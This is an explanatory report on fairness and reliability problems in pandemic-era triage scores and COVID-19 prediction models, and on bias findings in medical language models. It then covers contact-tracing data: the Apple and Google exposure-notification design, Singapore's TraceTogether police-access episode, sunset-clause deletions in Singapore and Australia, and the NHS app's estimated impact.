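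Hermsen and colleagues tested the score more directly on 7,660 patients, 90% of whom had COVID-19. They built their models at 12 hospitals and checked them at the other ten, with these results:

| Group at the ten hospitals | Died | SOFA predicted | SOFA plus age predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic (58 patients) | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

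Adding age helped because Black patients tend to become critically ill at a younger age. Many states had removed age from their plans, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Removing it was meant to protect older people, but may have made the plans less fair to Black patients.

SOFA also had a more basic fault, which was that it barely predicted who would die. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived at the ten hospitals, the one who died had the higher score only 54% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Adding age raised this to 62%. A hospital that rationed ventilators by SOFA alone would have been unfair to some groups and would have chosen patients almost at random.

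### Machine-learned COVID-19 models

Researchers built many prediction models for COVID-19, but few were good enough to use. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a running review last updated in 2022, covers 606 models, or tests of models, that predict who will catch the disease or become seriously ill. The reviewers rated 29 at low risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 545 at high risk. Even the 29 needed more validation before hospitals used them, though a few, such as QCovid and the ISARIC4C Deterioration model, had performed adequately.

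Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, of which 61 were relevant and well enough documented to review in detail. They judged none of the 61 potentially useful in clinical practice.

"Risk of bias" in these reviews mostly means that a study's design makes a model look better than it is, not that the model disadvantages a group of people. For example, some researchers compared scans of adults who had COVID-19 with scans of children who did not, so a model could score well by learning to tell adults from children. But poor design also hides unfairness. Of the 37 deep-learning papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in detail, 26 did not report the demographics of the patients in each part of their data, so nobody could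 check whether the models worked equally well for everyone.

Howard and Borenstein feared that AI would build old biases more widely into healthcare. In 2020 the more immediate problem was that most of the models did not work reliably for anyone, which also limited the harm they could do. However, the reviews cover only published models, and hospitals can buy software that has never appeared in a paper.

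### Learning from emergency behavior

Howard and Borenstein also claimed, less prominently, that AI adopted in the crisis would learn biases from people's changed behavior. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain normally visit a clinic each month and 50 of them are seriously ill. If 500 of those with milder pain stay home in April 2020, the clinic sees 50 serious cases among 500 patients. A model trained on that month's data would learn that the risk of serious illness is 10% instead of the usual 5%.

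The model would then overestimate everyone's risk once patients returned. This error would become a bias if some groups had changed their behavior more than others. For example, if people who depended on buses stayed away unless they were very ill, while car owners came as usual, the model would rate bus passengers as sicker and might keep doing so for years.

Howard and Borenstein's claim is plausible, but so far there is little direct evidence for it. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* mentions concerns that models would stop working as patients and medical practice changed. In the better studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing models tested on new patients scored only 0.56 to 0.78, but differences between hospitals could explain much of that gap.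 Moss and Metcalf mention early signs that delivery and scheduling systems were working badly during the pandemic. That is the reverse problem, because those systems were trained on normal behavior and then used when behavior was abnormal.

### Bias in medical language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can learn bias from text as well as patient records. *Same child, different risk* (2026) cites research in which four commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race.

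*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) reports a test of three popular Chinese models on four tasks: writing cases for medical teaching, helping with diagnosis, choosing treatment and assessing what patients need. The researchers looked for bias by patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. They found that bias was common, though less often linked to education than to the other four factors.

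Qwen, one of the three models, suggested that women needed less pain medication, a result close to the column's example about pain. It also suggested transferring uninsured patients more often. The biases varied with the model and the task, so a hospital cannot assume that a result for one product applies to another.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, compared language models with conventional machine learning for emergency department triage. The language models coped better with missing data and with changes in the kinds of patients, which would help with the problem of emergency behavior. But the researchers also tested for bias across combinations of sex and race, and they call it pervasive. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a tool that works better in a crisis and one that treats patients more evenly.

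### Ethics with urgency

About six weeks after the column, Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) proposed something more demanding in *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*. CSER, the Cambridge center where some of them worked, published a summary, *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), which lists as a minimum quick exercises to anticipate risks, checks that a system behaves as intended, and continuing independent ethical oversight. Heaven (2020) reports in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis* that Whittlestone wanted ethics to become simply a part of how people make and use AI.

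Both teams thought that AI could help in the pandemic and that organizations should plan ahead. Howard and Borenstein accepted that some protections might have to lapse temporarily, but Tzachor and colleagues held that urgency never justifies neglecting oversight, so oversight has to become fast enough for a crisis. In the interview, Whittlestone said that anyone using AI to prioritize patients needs an ethical framework before they start.

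Tzachor and colleagues also expect ethical review to speed up the use of AI, because the public will trust it more. Whittlestone thought hospitals might have used AI more widely in 2020 if its designers had considered ethics from the start. The reviews of COVID-19 models suggest another obstacle, since most of the models had technical faults that public trust would not have fixed. The reviews do support calls for reliability checks, which could have caught small samples and unsuitable comparison groups early.

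The ventilator plans are a harder case for both proposals because the people who wrote them had considered ethics and still chose a score that overestimated Black patients' risk. Maryland's framework was published in 2019, before the pandemic. Miller and colleagues showed the overestimate using records from 2014 and 2015, so someone could have run the same test before COVID-19 patients needed ventilators.

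## Contact-tracing data and what happened to it

Contact-tracing apps created a new record of who had been near whom, unlike biased triage tools, which relied on patient records that existed long before COVID-19. In their MIT Sloan Management Review column, Howard and Borenstein feared that organizations would keep the contact-tracing data for other uses. They asked about sunset clauses and about deleting the data when people requested it or EU rules required it.

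Five days before the column appeared, four Republican US senators proposed a bill that would have required companies to delete tracking data once the crisis was over, according to VentureBeat's *How Congress is shaping data privacy laws during the pandemic*. Congress never passed it, but Australia's parliament passed a deletion rule for its government's own app two days after the column appeared.

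### How the Apple and Google system worked

The Apple and Google "app" in the column was actually a set of functions in the phone's software that health authorities could use to build their own apps, as Google's *Update layanan Exposure Notifications API*, the Indonesian version of a notice to developers, makes clear. The design was public before the column came out. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), dated April, sets out these steps:

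1. Once a day, each phone generates a random 16-byte key. It stores the last 14 of these keys.
2. The phone uses the day's key and the time to calculate an identifier, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth. The identifier changes about every 15 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*.
3. Other phones nearby record the identifiers they receive.
4. A user who tests positive can agree to upload recent daily keys to a server. If a user never tests positive, the keys never leave the phone.
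5. Every participating phone regularly downloads the new keys, recalculates the identifiers and looks for them among those it has recorded.

The calculation in step 2 is

identifier = AES(K, t)

where AES is a standard cipher, K is a second key that the phone derives from the daily key, and t is the number of the current ten-minute interval. Nobody without the daily key can feasibly tell that two identifiers came from the same phone. Anyone who has the key can work out all 144 possible identifiers for that day, so phones can find matches without a central list of encounters.

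Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* gives the example of two strangers, Alice and Bob, who have a long conversation a few feet apart. Suppose they talk for half an hour on a Monday, and each phone records two or three of the other's identifiers. On Thursday Bob tests positive and agrees to upload his keys. Even if he uploads all 14, they total about 280 bytes of random numbers and start times, with no names or places. Alice's phone downloads Bob's keys along with everyone else's and finds that his Monday key produces the identifiers it recorded. It then warns her that she may have caught the virus. The server has no record that she met Bob, and the warning does not name him, though she might guess if she had seen few people that week.

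The protection is incomplete. Someone who had recorded Bluetooth signals in several shops could use Bob's uploaded keys to trace his movements between them, though only within a single day, because each day's key is independent of the others. The specification also forbids the server's operator to keep metadata about who uploaded what, but the cryptography cannot enforce this rule.

### What a central store changes

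In a centralized system, Bob uploads the identifiers his phone received, and officials can look up the people they belong to. They then phone Alice. This lets them ask her questions and arrange a test, but it also leaves the government with a record that she and Bob met. The central store for COVIDSafe, Australia's app, held registration data, diagnostic information, encrypted IDs and records of Bluetooth contacts, according to OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* (2022). (The OAIC is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator.)

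The column's fears apply very differently to the two designs:

| Fear | Apple and Google | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations keep the data | The server has only random keys from infected users | The operator has identities and encounters until it deletes them |
| Someone uses the data for another purpose | Police would generally need both people's phones to show that they met | Police can ask the operator |
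| Someone profits from the data | The keys alone are worth little | A list of who met whom could be valuable |
| People want their data back | Most of it is on their own phones | They depend on the operator |
| Tracking becomes an entrenched practice | Possible, since the function is part of the phone's software | Possible |

### Police access in Singapore

The clearest case of secondary use came from Singapore, whose centralized TraceTogether system ran on phones or on a small token. According to the Singapore news site Mothership (2021), Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, wrote on Facebook in June 2020 that only authorized contact tracers would use the data. But on 4 January 2021, a junior home affairs minister told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed police to obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to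 Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave the assurance.

Singapore's government conceded its error and promised a law on 8 January in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the website of its digital ministry, MDDI. Parliament passed the law on 2 February (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), the opposition politician Sylvia Lim said the government could have avoided the furore by being clear about police powers from the start.

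MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out the new rules. Public agencies could use identifiable data only for contact tracing, except that police could use it to investigate seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and causing death. These limits overrode all other laws. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to S$20,000, four times the maximum Tan had cited a month earlier.

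Shanmugam (2022) reported in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that police had requested the data only once, to investigate a murder in May 2020. Still, the episode supports Howard and Borenstein's advice to decide early how else data may be used. More than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token before any specific law limited what police could do with their data. Howard and Borenstein had stressed profit as the motive for reusing data, but here the motive was criminal investigation, which the minister responsible had apparently not foreseen.

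The law also had a sunset clause with no fixed date. Under section 82(8), a minister had to name the day after which the country no longer needed the systems to control COVID-19. The operator then had to stop collecting data and delete what it held. According to MOH's *TraceTogether Data* (2023), the health ministry stopped all uploads of Bluetooth data on 26 April 2022 and had deleted the identifiable data from its own servers by 9 February 2023. The minister eventually named 5 January 2024, more than 20 months after the last upload. Until then, the government kept people's registration details so that it could restart the systems quickly if a dangerous variant appeared.

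By 1 February 2024 it had deleted those too, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The one exception is the data from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely because someone may challenge the conviction or sentence years later. That reason is sound, but it means police will still hold some contact-tracing data after the system that collected it has closed.

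Deleting the data also made TraceTogether harder to evaluate. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked how many cases it had found that ordinary tracing would have missed. The health ministry replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that it no longer had detailed data because it had deleted the records. It could give only an estimate of 600,000 quarantine orders, with TraceTogether supplementing conventional tracing, and a total cost of about S$180 million. Those figures are not enough to determine whether the program was worth the money.

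The sunset clause doesn't fully explain this gap, since the 2021 law covered only data that identified people and left anonymized data available for research. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023) did study the contacts found and the time saved between August 2021 and February 2022. The ministry could presumably have kept similar summary figures for the whole program.

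### A sunset clause that worked

Australia's COVIDSafe is a fairer test of whether such clauses work, because its deletion rule was in place less than a month after the app launched on 26 April 2020. As in Singapore, a minister decided when the program ended. Section 94P of the Privacy Act then required the health department to stop collecting data at once, delete everything in the central store "as soon as reasonably practicable", and tell users.

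The minister ended the program on 16 August 2022. The department deleted the data store and all its backups on 30 September, and the OAIC checked the evidence and published its findings in November. The law behind the app was automatically repealed that month. While the app was running, Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security also monitored secondary use by reviewing whether six intelligence agencies were obeying the data rules, according to the OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022* (2022).

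The regulator, OAIC, found one small fault and rated the department only partly compliant on notification. The department had told users about the deletion, but had said only in a notice in the disabled app that it could no longer collect their data. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) nevertheless stated to parliament that the regulator found the department had met all its privacy obligations. Once the department had deleted users' details, it could not message them to say so and had to rely on its websites.

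The data was probably easier to delete because hardly anyone wanted it. A government might be slower to delete data that still helped police solve crimes or earned money. More than 7.9 million people registered, but only 792 infected users uploaded their data, about one for every 10,000 registrations. Those uploads identified 2,829 potential close contacts. Nobody uploaded anything in the last nine months, so here too the app stayed open long after it had stopped being useful. Information Age reported the closure under the headline *Government kills failed $21m COVIDSafe app*.

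Australia's Archives Act required the department to keep aggregated statistics, which is why figures showing COVIDSafe's failure are available, while most of the figures that would show whether TraceTogether succeeded are not.

### How Apple and Google's system ended

Howard and Borenstein asked how anyone could take tracking powers back from companies. Apple and Google, which had promised that health authorities would use their system only for managing COVID-19, gave up their powers by closing it in stages in 2023. An iPhone update, iOS 16.4, let health authorities switch the system off in their areas, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 16.4 allows health authorities to end their support*. Most US states stopped using it when the federal public health emergency expired on 11 May, according to Powers in *Successful COVID-19 Exposure Notification System Shuts Down in Most States*. The national servers,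 which a public health laboratories' association had hosted, closed at the same time. Google withdrew the functions from Android on 18 September 2023, according to its notice.

This was a good outcome for privacy, but it depended on the companies' choice. Wehealth, which ran an exposure app, told users that it did not know why Apple and Google were closing the system and "had no choice or say". Its users were asking why this was happening while cases were rising. The two companies could end a public health tool, and presumably could also have kept it running against a government's wishes.

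Wehealth put its pandemic infrastructure to a new use. It had developed its app with the University of Arizona and had always run its own key server, as Halai explains in *Exposure Notifications in the US after Public Health Emergency*. After the shutdown, it invited people to keep the app and offered it to health departments as a platform for "all hazard" preparedness. It was also working on a new exposure protocol that would cover more than COVID-19 and would not need Apple's or Google's support. The new use is close to the old one, and anybody who dislikes it can delete the app. Even so, a tool that people installed for one emergency became permanent, which is roughly the pattern Howard and Borenstein expected.

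### What too little data costs

Public health researchers can reply that caution about data also leads to deaths. The best-documented figure comes from Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. They estimate that the app's contact tracing prevented about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths between September 2020 and September 2021.

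The researchers started from about 7 million exposure notifications and used later positive tests to estimate how many of the people notified were infected. They then allowed for people who would have found out some other way, and estimated how many infections the rest prevented by seeing fewer people. The notifications reached people at higher risk. People who received one were always at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a random person over 16 was to test positive, and in May 2021 they were 26 times as likely.

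The weakest part of the estimate is how people behaved after a notification, because the app did not record it. Kendall and colleagues reached their range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths by varying their assumptions about how much people cut their contacts. If people's actual behaviour fell outside those assumptions, the true figure could fall outside the range. *Impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app for England and Wales*, a plainer account of the same research, acknowledges that there is no good data on when people learned of their exposure by other routes. The team was also not disinterested, since it included people from the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app.

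A change to the app's settings in October 2020 makes the estimate more believable. The change led the app to send 2.9 times as many notifications per infected user, and the estimated share of cases prevented rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. But that rise was estimated with the same kind of modeling, and there was no comparison group without the app.

The NHS app ran on Apple and Google's system, which didn't give the government a list of who had met whom. Australia's COVIDSafe had such a list and found very few contacts. This doesn't prove that the private design works better, since Australia had far fewer infections to trace for much of the period. Singapore's government credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. The comparison between the NHS app and COVIDSafe still weakens the claim that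 saving lives required a central store of data. However, the NHS app's anonymous design is part of the reason nobody can say more exactly how many lives it saved.

A bigger loss of data in Britain came from a lack of testing rather than from privacy concerns. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its official review of the country's testing and tracing, the *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that a shortage of coordinated laboratory capacity had halted widespread community testing by March 2020, which left policymakers with little information about how the virus was spreading. The later apps were also hard to use for people with poor access to technology. The inquiry's nine recommendations include better data collection.

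Its remit also covered preserving infrastructure and capacity for future pandemics. This can be compatible with sunset clauses if they apply only to personal data and the government keeps the software, trained staff and summary statistics. Singapore went further and dismantled TraceTogether's servers, so it would have to rebuild them for the next outbreak.
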